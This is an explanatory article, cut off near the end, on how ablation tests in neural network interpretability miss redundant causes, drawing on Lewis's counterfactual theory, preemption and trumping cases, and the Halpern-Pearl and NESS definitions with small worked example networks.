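# Redundant, overdetermined and preempted causes inside neural networks

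## What does it mean to test a part of a neural network by removing it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the work traces an output to the parts of the network responsible for it. To check a part, researchers usually remove it by switching it off, then run the network again on the same input and see whether the output changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, recounts that the practice spread after 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used such interventions to score the causal importance of neurons and attention heads.

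Removing a suspected cause to see whether the effect disappears is an old test, and it has long been known to miss some genuine causes. The effect can remain after a genuine cause is removed, either because a second cause was enough on its own (overdetermination) or because a backup took the first cause's place (preemption). The same problem arises when testing neural networks, because they contain many parts that do similar work.

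### Neurons, attention heads and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its smallest unit, the neuron, holds one number. The network computes that number by multiplying each of the neuron's inputs by a weight, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs.

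Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more structure than this. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is a running sum. It starts out as the token's own vector, and every layer adds something to it:

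new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. The attention output comes from a set of attention heads. Each head takes information from the streams of earlier tokens and adds a vector to the stream of the current one, independently of the other heads in its layer. Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

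After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream at the final token by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a share from each head and each MLP layer. The network rescales the stream just before the unembedding, so the shares add up to the logit only if that scale factor is held fixed. Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often track the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" after the words "The Colosseum is in".

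A component here is any part of the network that researchers can change separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. An intact run is one in which they change nothing.

### The network as a causal model

Statisticians and philosophers often describe causes with a structural causal model, which consists of variables and functions. Conditions outside the model set the first variables, and each later variable has a function that computes its value from earlier ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, point out that a network already has this form. The prompt is the outside condition, the activations and logits are the variables, and the functions are the ones the computer runs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write out a small network this way neuron by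 neuron, where each hidden neuron's function is the ReLU of a weighted sum.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. All the other functions stay the same, and the later variables take the values those functions now give them. Setting variable Z to the value z′ is written do(Z = z′).

Researchers who study a neural network know every function in it, down to the last weight, and can set any value and rerun the calculation as often as they like. Doctors and economists, by contrast, have to guess at the functions in their models and can seldom intervene at will. But network researchers don't know what the variables mean, since nothing labels a neuron with what it stands for. Geiger and colleagues remark that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a network. Even so, two people could agree on every number in every possible run and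 still disagree about whether a given neuron caused the output.

### What to put in the gap

Removing a component means replacing its output with a value that takes away its contribution, because later functions still need an input. This is called ablation, and its common versions differ in which value they use.

Zero ablation replaces a component's value with zero. It is the easiest method to program, but zero has no special meaning for most components. If a neuron's value normally stays around 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike those they received in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average value over many inputs. This usually disrupts the network less, but the average can also be a value that never occurs. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda: if the values of two neurons always lie on a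 circle, their average is the centre, a point the values never reach.

Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from a run on some other input, so the replacement is one the component really produces. The results are noisy, because one draw may push the output up and the next may push it down. McGrath and colleagues therefore used values from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the results. This differs from mean ablation, which averages the component's values before passing them on. Suppose a component outputs 3 on half of all inputs and −3 on the other half, and a later component squares that output. Mean ablation passes on 0, whose square is 0. Resample ablation passes on 3 or −3, and the square is 9 either way.

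Researchers often want to remove one piece of information and leave the rest, so they choose a second prompt that differs from the original only in that piece. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A contrasting prompt, "The Louvre is in", changes the landmark and keeps the rest. The Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and keeps the landmark. In noising, researchers run the original prompt and give one component its value from the contrasting prompt, to see whether the answer breaks. In denoising, they run the contrasting prompt and give one component its value from the original, to see whether the answer "Rome" returns. Neither method tests the information that the two prompts share. For example, a component that only represents that a place name should come next has much the same value on both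 prompts, so swapping it has little effect.

Noising tests whether a component's original value is necessary to keep the answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The contrasting prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's value from the original run already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is still missing.

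### Total effect and direct effect

When researchers change a component, its own addition to the output changes, and so may every later component that depends on it. The total effect counts all of this. The direct effect counts only the component's own addition, with everything else frozen. McGrath and colleagues give the definitions in the notation of causal models. Let u be the input, Y the output of interest (one logit, say), Z the component, z′ its replacement value, M all the other components, and m(u) the values those have in the intact run. Then:

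Total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

Direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Y(u) is simply the intact output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because the later components go on computing with the altered value.

A network of three components shows how far apart the two can be. Let the output be A + B + C, and let the input be a number x. A doubles the input. B is half of A. C is three times the input, minus A. With x = 2:

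| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Set A to 0, recompute B and C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Set A to 0, hold B and C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The total effect of removing A is 6 − 8 = −2, while the direct effect is 4 − 8 = −4. They differ because removing A also lowers B's contribution by 2 and raises C's by 4. Increases like C's also happen in real language models, where they are a form of self-repair. No other component depends on B, so the total and direct effects of removing it are both −2. A therefore matters twice as much as B when measured by direct effect, but the same amount when measured by total effect.

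In a transformer, researchers can estimate a component's direct effect without a second run. They multiply its output by the unembedding matrix, keeping the scale factor at its value from the intact run, to get the component's share of the logit. For zero ablation, the direct effect equals this share exactly. Only components at the final token position have a direct effect on the prediction, because anything computed at an earlier token must pass through an attention head to reach the final position.

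The definitions above come from McGrath and colleagues, but terminology varies among authors. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the change that follows an intervention on a component, and "total effect" only for the result of changing the input.

### When a change makes a cause

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E depends causally on an event C if two conditions hold: if C had occurred, E would have occurred, and if C had not occurred, E would not have. This relation is called counterfactual dependence. When the network runs intact, the component is active and the output occurs, so the first condition already holds, and ablation tests the second. Lewis did not think causation required dependence, since a chain of dependences could also link a cause to its effect. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have largely taken the counterfactual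 theory for granted without attending to its pitfalls.

Lewis's definition needs adjusting for networks because a neuron always has some value, whereas a rock is either thrown or not. "If C had not occurred" therefore has no single meaning until the experimenter chooses a replacement value. Mueller and colleagues give an example from grammar. After "The key", a language model should prefer "is" to "are". If researchers replace neurons' values with those from "The keys", the neurons found to matter are those sensitive to singular and plural. If they use average values instead, a neuron that is active on the word "dog" may also seem to matter in sentences about dogs, even though it doesn't help explain how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects in general.

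The effect is also a matter of degree. Ablating a head often reduces the logit difference but rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one, so researchers measure the change and apply a threshold. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) denoised the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. Under that rule, whether a head is detected depends partly on the other heads. The same effect could pass in a network whose other heads do almost nothing and fail in one where effects vary widely. Results also depend on the replacement value and the measure. Zhang and Nanda detected different sets of heads when they changed how they corrupted the prompt or scored the output.

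Mueller notes that researchers begin with continuous effect sizes and often finish with a circuit, a set of components said to carry out the behaviour. Only these components then count as causes. He calls the cut-off for including a component arbitrary. In the three-component network above, a cut-off of 3 would count A as a cause if we measured its direct effect, but not if we measured its total effect.

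No choice of threshold helps with a still smaller network, which has two components, A and B. On a certain input, each component outputs 1, and the network outputs their sum, capped at 1. The intact network therefore outputs 1. Setting either component to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other still supplies 1, so the total and direct effects of each component are exactly zero. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0.

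Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Mueller describes a similar case, in which either of two neurons can drive a third nearly to its maximum, so the second adds little once the first is active. Researchers usually remove components one at a time, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added component. Anyone who tested the OR gate this way would rule out A as a cause, then B, and have no component left to explain the output of 1.

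## Which causes does the removal test miss?

Philosophers knew about the OR gate's problem long before anyone ablated a network, and one of their stock examples is a firing squad. Eight soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have been fatal. If one soldier had held fire, the prisoner would still have died, so the death doesn't depend on any single shot. David Lewis defines the general case in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986). Two events are redundant causes of a third if all three occur, either of the two would have been enough without the other, and the third would not have occurred if both had been absent.

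Lewis sorts these cases into overdetermination and preemption. In overdetermination, the two events play equal roles, so either both count as causes or neither does. Schaffer (2003) gives the example of two rocks that break a window, where neither arrives first or knocks the other off course. In preemption, one event causes the effect, and the other is a backup that would have caused it otherwise. People firmly judge that the first event is a cause and the backup is not, but the removal test gives the same result for both events.

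Philosophers usually draw such cases as neuron diagrams, which, despite their name, don't model trained neural networks. A circle stands for an event, such as an officer's order, and a filled circle means that the event occurred. One kind of arrow makes the next circle "fire" and another kind stops it from firing. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) describes the diagrams' main purpose as sharing and explaining causal situations. The circles have no learned weights, and in the usual version they are only on or off (Beckers and Vennekens, 2014, *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*). Lewis wasn't describing real neurons either. He used a neuron that fires harder if two others stimulate it, and said he believed this to be fictitious. The small networks below are also hand-made, but they take graded values and a researcher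 could run ablations on them.

### Two networks with one removal table

For overdetermination, take the OR gate again, with components A1 and A2 and the output

Y = min(1, A1 + A2)

On the input of interest, A1 and A2 both equal 1. ReLU neurons can compute the cap exactly, since min(1, x) = x − ReLU(x − 1).

For early preemption, let a second component B respond to the first:

B = ReLU(1 − A1)

Y = A1 + B

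A1 again equals 1, so B = ReLU(0) = 0, and the whole output of 1 comes from A1. If a researcher sets A1 to 0, B rises to 1 and the output stays at 1.

| Components removed | Output, overdetermination | Output, early preemption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | 1 | 1 |
| The other one (A2 or B) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are identical, so nobody could tell from removal results alone which network produced them. The networks differ in the intact run, where A2 is at 1 and adds to the sum but B is at 0 and adds nothing. If we remove A1 while holding the other component at its intact value, the output drops to 0 in the network with B but stays at 1 in the network with A2. So A1 has a direct effect of −1 in the preemption network and 0 in the overdetermination network, although its total effect is 0 in both.

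Walkingshaw and Erwig present two diagrams. In the first, a private charges if a general or a major orders it. In the second, the general's order also blocks the major's. The private does the same thing in both diagrams for every combination of orders. But when both officers give the order, Walkingshaw and Erwig's program for finding causes identifies each officer as a sufficient cause in the first diagram and only the general in the second.

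Mueller suggests that in preemption, a simple ablation will find the component that causes the output and miss only the backup. This is right if the backup compensates for only part of the ablation's effect. Here B compensates for all of it, so ablating components one at a time misses A1 too.

In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues for a principle of presumption, that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports it. Under this principle, removal results alone aren't enough to call a cause preempted. In his example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, and Julie gives him a whole one. Bob would have died without Jane's half, so a removal test identifies only Julie's dose as a cause. But nothing stopped Jane's poison from working, and Dyrkolbotn counts her as a contributor. In the overdetermination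 network, this case corresponds to A1 = 0.5 and A2 = 1. Removing A1 doesn't change the outcome, even though its 0.5 went into the sum.

### Chains of dependence

Lewis's original theory could handle some preemption cases. In *Causation* (1973), he defined a causal chain as a sequence of events in which each depends on the one before. One event causes another if such a chain leads from the first to the second.

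This handles preemption when something cuts off the backup well before the main process finishes, which is what makes it early. To see it in the network, insert an intermediate step D that copies A1:

D = A1

B = ReLU(1 − A1)

Y = D + B

In the intact run, A1 and D are 1, B is 0 and Y is 1. Beckers and Vennekens draw early preemption with the same wiring, except that their diagram has a neuron in place of this network's constant 1. Checking the chain requires two tests.

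1. Set A1 to 0. D falls to 0, so D depends on A1.
2. Put A1 back to 1 and set D to 0. B still receives a 1 from A1, so it stays at 0. Y is now 0 + 0 = 0, so Y depends on D.

A chain therefore runs from A1 through D to Y, and A1 is a cause even though removing it leaves Y unchanged. Lewis says the intermediate step must be neither too early nor too late. A1 is too early, because removing it activates the backup. A component M = D + B, just before the output, would be too late, because M equals 1 with or without A1.

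In a network, do(D = 0) leaves A1 unchanged by definition, even though D is a copy of A1, so A1 still holds off B. This matches how Lewis traces causes. He rules out what he calls backtracking, which here would be the argument that if D had been 0, A1 would have been 0 too and B would have supplied the 1. He says that without D, the earlier event would still have held off the backup and would merely have failed to produce D. The second test also gives A1's direct effect, because B keeps its intact value.

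Chains of dependence can sometimes identify overdetermining causes as well. Lewis credits Martin Bunzl with noticing that such causes often combine to produce an intermediate event that neither would have produced alone. In the OR gate, that event is the sum x = A1 + A2 reaching 2 before the cap. Removing A1 lowers x to 1, so x = 2 depends on A1. Setting x to 0 lowers Y to 0, so Y depends on x. The same reasoning applies to A2, so both count as causes. But the two links involve different changes to x. Removing A1 lowers x only to 1, and Y is still 1 at that value. Lewis accepts chains with this mismatch because he holds that causation is always transitive, which other philosophers deny.

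### When only the effect stops the backup

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. This is late preemption, and in *Causation as Influence* (2000) Lewis calls it the most familiar sort of preemption. A chain of dependence can't link Suzy's throw to the shattering. Suppose we pick Suzy's rock in mid-flight as the intermediate event. Without it, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle a moment later. The same is true of any other point on the path. Nothing stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle until the bottle is already broken, so the shattering doesn't depend on any earlier event in Suzy's process.

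Lewis first dealt with this problem by adding quasi-dependence. If Suzy made the same throw under the same laws with Billy absent, the shattering would depend on her throw. Lewis thought that whether a process is causal should depend only on the process and the laws, not on what else is happening nearby. Suzy's actual throw therefore also counts as a cause. The comparison is easy to run on a network by removing the backup and then the suspected cause. With B held at 0 in the preemption network, removing A1 changes the output from 1 to 0.

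He later called quasi-dependence a bad idea. One of his reasons was a kind of case that Jonathan Schaffer described in *Trumping Preemption* (2000).

### Trumping

A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. If the orders had conflicted, the soldiers would have obeyed the major, so they seem to advance because of the major's order and not the sergeant's. Lewis takes the example from Bas van Fraassen and credits Schaffer with discovering this type of case. The soldiers hear the sergeant's order too, and unlike Billy's rock, it isn't obviously cut short anywhere.

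Let A1 be the major's order and A2 the sergeant's, with 1 for "advance", −1 for "retreat" and 0 for silence. This formula makes the soldiers follow the major if he speaks and the sergeant if he doesn't:

Y = A1 + (1 − |A1|) × A2

When both orders are 1, Y is 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Removing either order leaves Y at 1, and removing both changes it to 0. This is the third case with the same removal table.

Quasi-dependence now gives the wrong answer. When the major is silent, the soldiers' advance depends on the sergeant, because removing A2 takes Y from 1 to 0. If the sergeant's shout and its path to the soldiers' ears are the same whether or not the major speaks, quasi-dependence also counts the sergeant as a cause in the original story. The network also complicates the earlier advice to look at the intact run. A2 is at 1 here, as in the OR gate, but it contributes nothing, so a component's own value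 doesn't show whether later components use it.

Trumping may not be a separate kind of case. Lewis admits that hearing the major might block the sergeant's signal somewhere in a soldier's brain, which would make the case ordinary preemption. To exclude that possibility, Lewis (2004), in a longer version of *Causation as Influence*, uses an example in which a law of magic makes the first spell of the day take effect at midnight, with no steps in between. Merlin and then Morgana cast the same spell on a prince, and at midnight he becomes a frog. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, sees little reason to regard trumping as preemption at all.

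Whether the network above is a case of early preemption depends on how finely a researcher divides it into components. If the product (1 − |A1|) × A2 is a separate component, it is at 0 in the intact run, and the case is early preemption, with the path from A2 cut at the product. If the whole formula is one component, both orders reach it and no component along the way is at 0.

### Causation as influence

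By 2000 Lewis wanted an account that would cover both the rocks and the officers. His earlier test was whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. In the new account, C influences E if there is a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C, at least some of which would have changed whether, when or how E occurred. In the 2004 version, he compares this to finding out how a complicated machine fits together by wiggling one bit and seeing what else wiggles.

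A single removal tests only one alteration to a cause, so it can't show how the effect would respond to others. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the shattering would have changed accordingly, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Likewise, if the major had ordered a retreat, the soldiers would have retreated, but they would have ignored the same order from the sergeant. In the trumping network, setting A1 to −1 gives Y = −1, while setting A2 to −1 leaves Y at 1.

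Logits are well suited to such a test, because they take a range of values. Suppose that a component A2 feeds the backup in the preemption network:

Y = A1 + ReLU(A2 − A1)

Suppose the output Y, the logit of "Rome", is now the larger of A1 and A2, with A1 = 10 and A2 = 8. The highest logit among the other tokens is 5.

| Change | Logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A1 set to 0 | 8 |
| A2 set to 0 | 10 |
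| A1 set to 9, then to 11 | 9, then 11 |
| A2 set to 7, then to 9 | 10 both times |

Removing A1 doesn't change the network's answer, since "Rome" still beats its rival by 8 to 5, but it does change how strongly the network favours "Rome". Small changes to A1 pass straight through to the logit, while small changes to A2 don't, which matches the conclusion that A1 is the cause and A2 is the backup.

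That worked because the backup was weaker. If we raise A2 to 10, lowering either component by 1 changes nothing, and raising either by 1 lifts the logit to 11. Measuring influence no longer distinguishes the two, although the ReLU still outputs 0 and only A1's signal gets through. Lewis knew of a similar failure in a story by Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist reads Jones's brain, sees that he is about to do what she wants, and leaves him alone. If she had read anything else, she would have taken control and forced the same behaviour, so altering Jones's initial brain state would have made no difference to what he did. Lewis's solution is to keep using chains of influence. The initial state influences a later state, which includes her decision not to intervene. That later state influences the behaviour, because by then it is too late for her to change anything.

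Defining causation as influence does little for overdetermination. In the OR gate, Y stays at 1 for any value of A1 from 0 upwards. A1 would have to go negative before Y changed (at −0.5, Y falls to 0.5), and the definition leaves unclear whether that change is too distant to count. Lewis set the symmetric cases aside because he thought people's opinions about them were too unclear to test a theory. Interpretability researchers can't do that, because they need to know which components to include. Mueller also doubts that graded effects solve the problem, since components that push a later component towards similar values are still hard to find by changing them one at a time.

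The opposite worry is finding too many causes. A poisoned man who has just eaten dies a little more slowly, so his dinner influences his death. A distant planet's gravity very slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis replies that influence comes in degrees and that we ignore negligible amounts, just as we call a box empty when it has some dust in it. Researchers do much the same when they ignore effects below a cut-off size.

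In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer argues against the influence account, claiming that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one of his cases, Pam presses a button and Vic is electrocuted. Schaffer argues that her pressing it is obviously a cause, yet it doesn't influence the electrocution. The case matters for networks because a researcher can't make small changes to a component that works like a switch, fully on above some threshold. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, would keep a simple counterfactual theory. He argues that intuition goes against it in only some preemption cases, and that scientific practice gives good reason to want it.

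### Early and late in a forward pass

In a forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output), layer order takes the place of time in distinguishing early from late preemption. Lewis's theory allows for this, since he says that the events in a chain would normally be in temporal order but doesn't require it. A computer can process the heads of one layer in any order without changing the result, because only the values each component receives matter. Two heads in the same layer therefore can't switch each other off. If one preempts the other, the preempted head's causal chain has to be cut in a later component.

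Consider a running sum like the residual stream. It starts at 0, layer 1 adds A1, and layer 2 adds whatever is missing:

R1 = A1

B = ReLU(1 − R1)

R2 = R1 + B

With A1 = 1, the arithmetic here is the same as in the early preemption network, but the kind of case depends on which variable we take as the effect. We infer the classification below from Lewis's definitions, which he wrote for events in time.

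| Effect | With A1 | Without A1 | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum after layer 1 (R1) | 1 | 0 | Ordinary dependence |
| Sum reaching 1 at some layer | At layer 1 | At layer 2 | Late preemption |
| Sum after layer 2 (R2) | 1 | 1 | Early preemption, if the copy of R1 counts as a step |

If the effect is R1, there is no redundancy, and a simple removal test identifies the cause. If the effect is instead the sum reaching 1, it happens with or without the removal. Without the removal, B stays at 0 because the sum has already reached 1. This has the same structure as the bottle example, except that the delay is one layer instead of a fraction of a second. Lewis's appeal to when the effect occurs identifies A1 as the cause here, provided that layers can be treated as moments in time.

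If the effect is R2, the value that keeps B at 0 comes before the effect, so an intermediate step is possible. The calculation uses R1 twice, once in the final sum and once in B. A researcher who can change the copy in the final sum without changing B's copy has the equivalent of D and can find the chain. Changing R1 as a whole always activates the backup, so a researcher limited to that finds no chain.

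A transformer computes its final logits once per forward pass, after everything else, so they can't suppress any component in that pass. Late preemption therefore can't occur within a single pass if the effect is a final logit. It requires an effect that could happen at more than one point, such as the residual stream first favouring "Rome", or the word first appearing in a longer answer, where each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

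Whether two causes are redundant can depend on which effect we choose. Lewis's fictitious neuron fires feebly if one other neuron stimulates it and vigorously if two do. The two stimulating neurons are joint causes if we count vigorous firing as a different event from feeble firing, since the vigorous firing depends on both, but they are redundant if we count the two kinds of firing as the same event. Lewis thought there might be no right answer, because we have never settled how much an event can change and still be the same event. With logits, a researcher can settle the question by specifying which variable is the effect. Suppose two components each add 6 to the logit of "Rome", and the next-highest logit is 5. Removing one component lowers the "Rome" logit from 12 to 6, so each is a cause of that logit. But "Rome" still has the highest logit, so the two components are overdetermining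 causes of the answer, and removing them one at a time identifies neither as a cause of it.

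## Can a better definition of causation find them?

The removal test changes the suspected cause and lets everything after it respond, so a backup can hide a real cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the test but allowed researchers to fix some of the other variables while running it. *Causes and Explanations* illustrates the idea with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down, but fire B would have done so a little later, so the loss of the house doesn't depend on fire A. The loss would have depended on fire A if firefighters had arrived after fire A and before fire B.

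A definition that allowed any condition would count some events as causes when they weren't. For example, if fire A had never started, the loss of the house would have depended on fire B, even though fire B actually burned nothing. A definition has to exclude this condition but keep the one with the firefighters.

### The 2005 definition

The definition applies to a structural causal model. Let X be the suspected cause, which may be one variable or several, and let x be its value in the intact run. Let φ be the effect, stated as something true or false, such as "the output is at least 1". Then X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

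- **AC1.** In the intact run, X = x and φ is true.
- **AC2.** We can split the variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and find new values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that:
  - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ makes φ false;
  - (b) with X at x, φ stays true when we set any or all of W to w′, even if we also return any of the other variables in Z to their intact values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

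Informally, Z contains the process that leads from X to the effect. Part (a) is the removal test, run with W at the chosen values, and part (b) checks that those values don't disturb the process. AC3 removes irrelevant parts of a proposed cause. Without it, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

In the OR gate, Y = min(1, A1 + A2), and the components A1 and A2 are both 1. Each component can take only the values 0 and 1, and φ is "Y is at least 1". To test A1, we put A2 in W and set it to 0. Y is then 0 when A1 is 0, which satisfies part (a). When A1 is 1, Y is 1 whether A2 is 0 or 1, which satisfies part (b). A1 is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is A2.

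For preemption, take the version of the network in which A2 feeds the backup:

B = ReLU(A2 − A1)

Y = A1 + B

The 2005 definition can distinguish A1 from A2 when they are equal, which measuring influence can't do. If both are 1, B is 0. To test A1, we put B in W and hold it at 0. Setting A1 to 0 then gives Y = 0, so A1 is a cause. Y depends on A2 only if we first set A1 to 0. Then A2 = 0 gives Y = 0 and A2 = 1 gives Y = 1, so A2 passes part (a). But part (b) also requires φ to stay true when we return B to its intact value of 0, and doing so gives Y = 0 + 0 = 0. A2 therefore fails the definition, which is the right result for a backup.

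The words "any or all" in part (b) come from a correction. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a counterexample that Hopkins and Pearl found to the original 2001 definition. A prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl loads and shoots his own gun. Ann loads Bob's gun, Bob doesn't shoot, and Carl loads and shoots his. Under the 2001 version, Ann's loading is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if Bob had shot and Carl hadn't. Under the 2005 version, it is not a cause, because changing only Carl's action leaves the prisoner alive.

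### Halpern's modification

In 2015 Halpern replaced AC2 with a simpler condition: φ becomes false if we set X to some x′ while holding some set W of variables at their intact values. Part (b) is no longer necessary, because returning X to x restores the intact run. Halpern's motivation was that people arguing about Suzy and Billy point to what actually happened, that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

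In the preemption network, A1 still passes, since the test already held B at its intact value. A2 fails because A1 stays at 1 and Y can't fall below 1. In the OR gate, holding A2 at its intact value of 1 keeps Y at 1 whatever A1's value, so A1 alone isn't a cause. Changing both components makes φ false, but changing only one doesn't, so the pair is the cause. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

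| Component | Output after removing it alone | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 in the OR gate | 1 | Cause | Part of a cause |
| A1 in the preemption network | 1 | Cause | Cause |
| A2 in the preemption network | 1 | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Halpern proves that anything the 2015 version counts as a cause, or part of one, is also a cause under the 2005 version, so the 2015 version cannot find additional causes. Its advantage is that it excludes some odd ones. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, the 2005 version counts B's two voters as causes of A's victory, because it allows us to imagine eight of A's voters switching to the newcomer. A researcher who applied the 2005 version to a network could similarly list components that push against an answer as causes of that answer.

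The 2015 version also distinguishes an AND gate, where both components are necessary and each is a cause by itself, from an OR gate, where either component is sufficient and neither is a cause by itself. Under the 2005 version, each component is a cause in both gates. Halpern concedes that some people will prefer the 2005 result for OR gates.

### Holding components still in a real network

Researchers can run the 2015 test on a trained network. They first run the intact network on an input and save every component's value. Then they run the same input again with one component changed, while resetting chosen later components to their saved values.

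Halpern doesn't discuss neural networks, but two measurements that interpretability researchers already make are special cases of this test. To measure the total effect, they hold nothing, and to measure the direct effect, they hold every other component. If either one makes φ false, the component is a cause under the 2015 definition. The reverse isn't true, as the early preemption network with the intermediate step D shows. There D = A1, B = ReLU(1 − A1) and Y = D + B. If D counts as a separate component, setting A1 to 0 gives:

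| Components held at intact values | D | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (total effect) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D and B (direct effect) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both standard measurements give an effect of zero, and the cause shows up only in the run that holds B alone fixed. The same method works on the residual stream example. Holding B at 0 and removing A1 gives a final sum of 0, and this doesn't require changing one copy of the stream while leaving the other unchanged.

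The test puts the network into a state that it would never reach by itself, in which the primary is removed but the backup stays inactive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, raise the same worry about Suzy. Holding "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of "no" means imagining that Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly accurate throw misses. They allow that one might want to exclude such a setting. Under the 2015 definition, Suzy's throw would then no longer count as a cause, because no other setting shows it to be one.

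### NESS and degrees of responsibility

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for such cases. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the test perhaps the nearest thing in the legal literature to the Halpern-Pearl definition. In the OR gate, A1 = 1 is sufficient by itself, so it is a necessary element of the set that contains only A1 = 1. The same is true of A2 = 1, so both are causes.

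In this one-sentence form, the test doesn't exclude backups. In the preemption network, A2 = 1 also guarantees that Y is at least 1, whatever the value of A1, so A2 passes too. The test can also reject a component that contributes. In the poisoning case, A1 = 0.5 (Jane's half dose) and A2 = 1 (Julie's full dose). Any sufficient set that includes Jane's dose must also include Julie's, which is sufficient on its own. Dyrkolbotn points out that Jane is a cause under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, but not under the NESS test or Halpern's 2015 definition.

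All these tests give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern add a number, the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we must change from their intact values before the effect depends on the component. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

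For two redundant components, as in the OR gate, we must remove one before the output depends on the other, so k = 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. With ten components, any one of which is enough, we must remove nine, so each has a responsibility of 1/10. In the preemption network, A1 has a responsibility of 1 and A2 has a responsibility of 0. A1 gets the full value because B is already 0 in the intact run, so holding it there changes nothing. If we don't allow B to be held at 0, we have to remove A2 instead, and A1's responsibility falls to 1/2.

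Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to measure fault tolerance. In their example, a program meets its specification if a condition holds in at least one state, and the condition holds in three. Each state has a responsibility of 1/3, and the program would still meet its specification if any two failed. Responsibilities needn't add up to 1; those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6. Shapley values, by contrast, divide a total among the contributors. A low responsibility therefore shows how much redundancy surrounds a component, but is a poor measure of how much the component itself contributed.

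### Objections and replies

Changing the list of variables can change the verdict. Suppose that a researcher treats the ReLU that caps the OR gate's output as a component, C:

C = ReLU(A1 + A2 − 1)

Y = A1 + A2 − C

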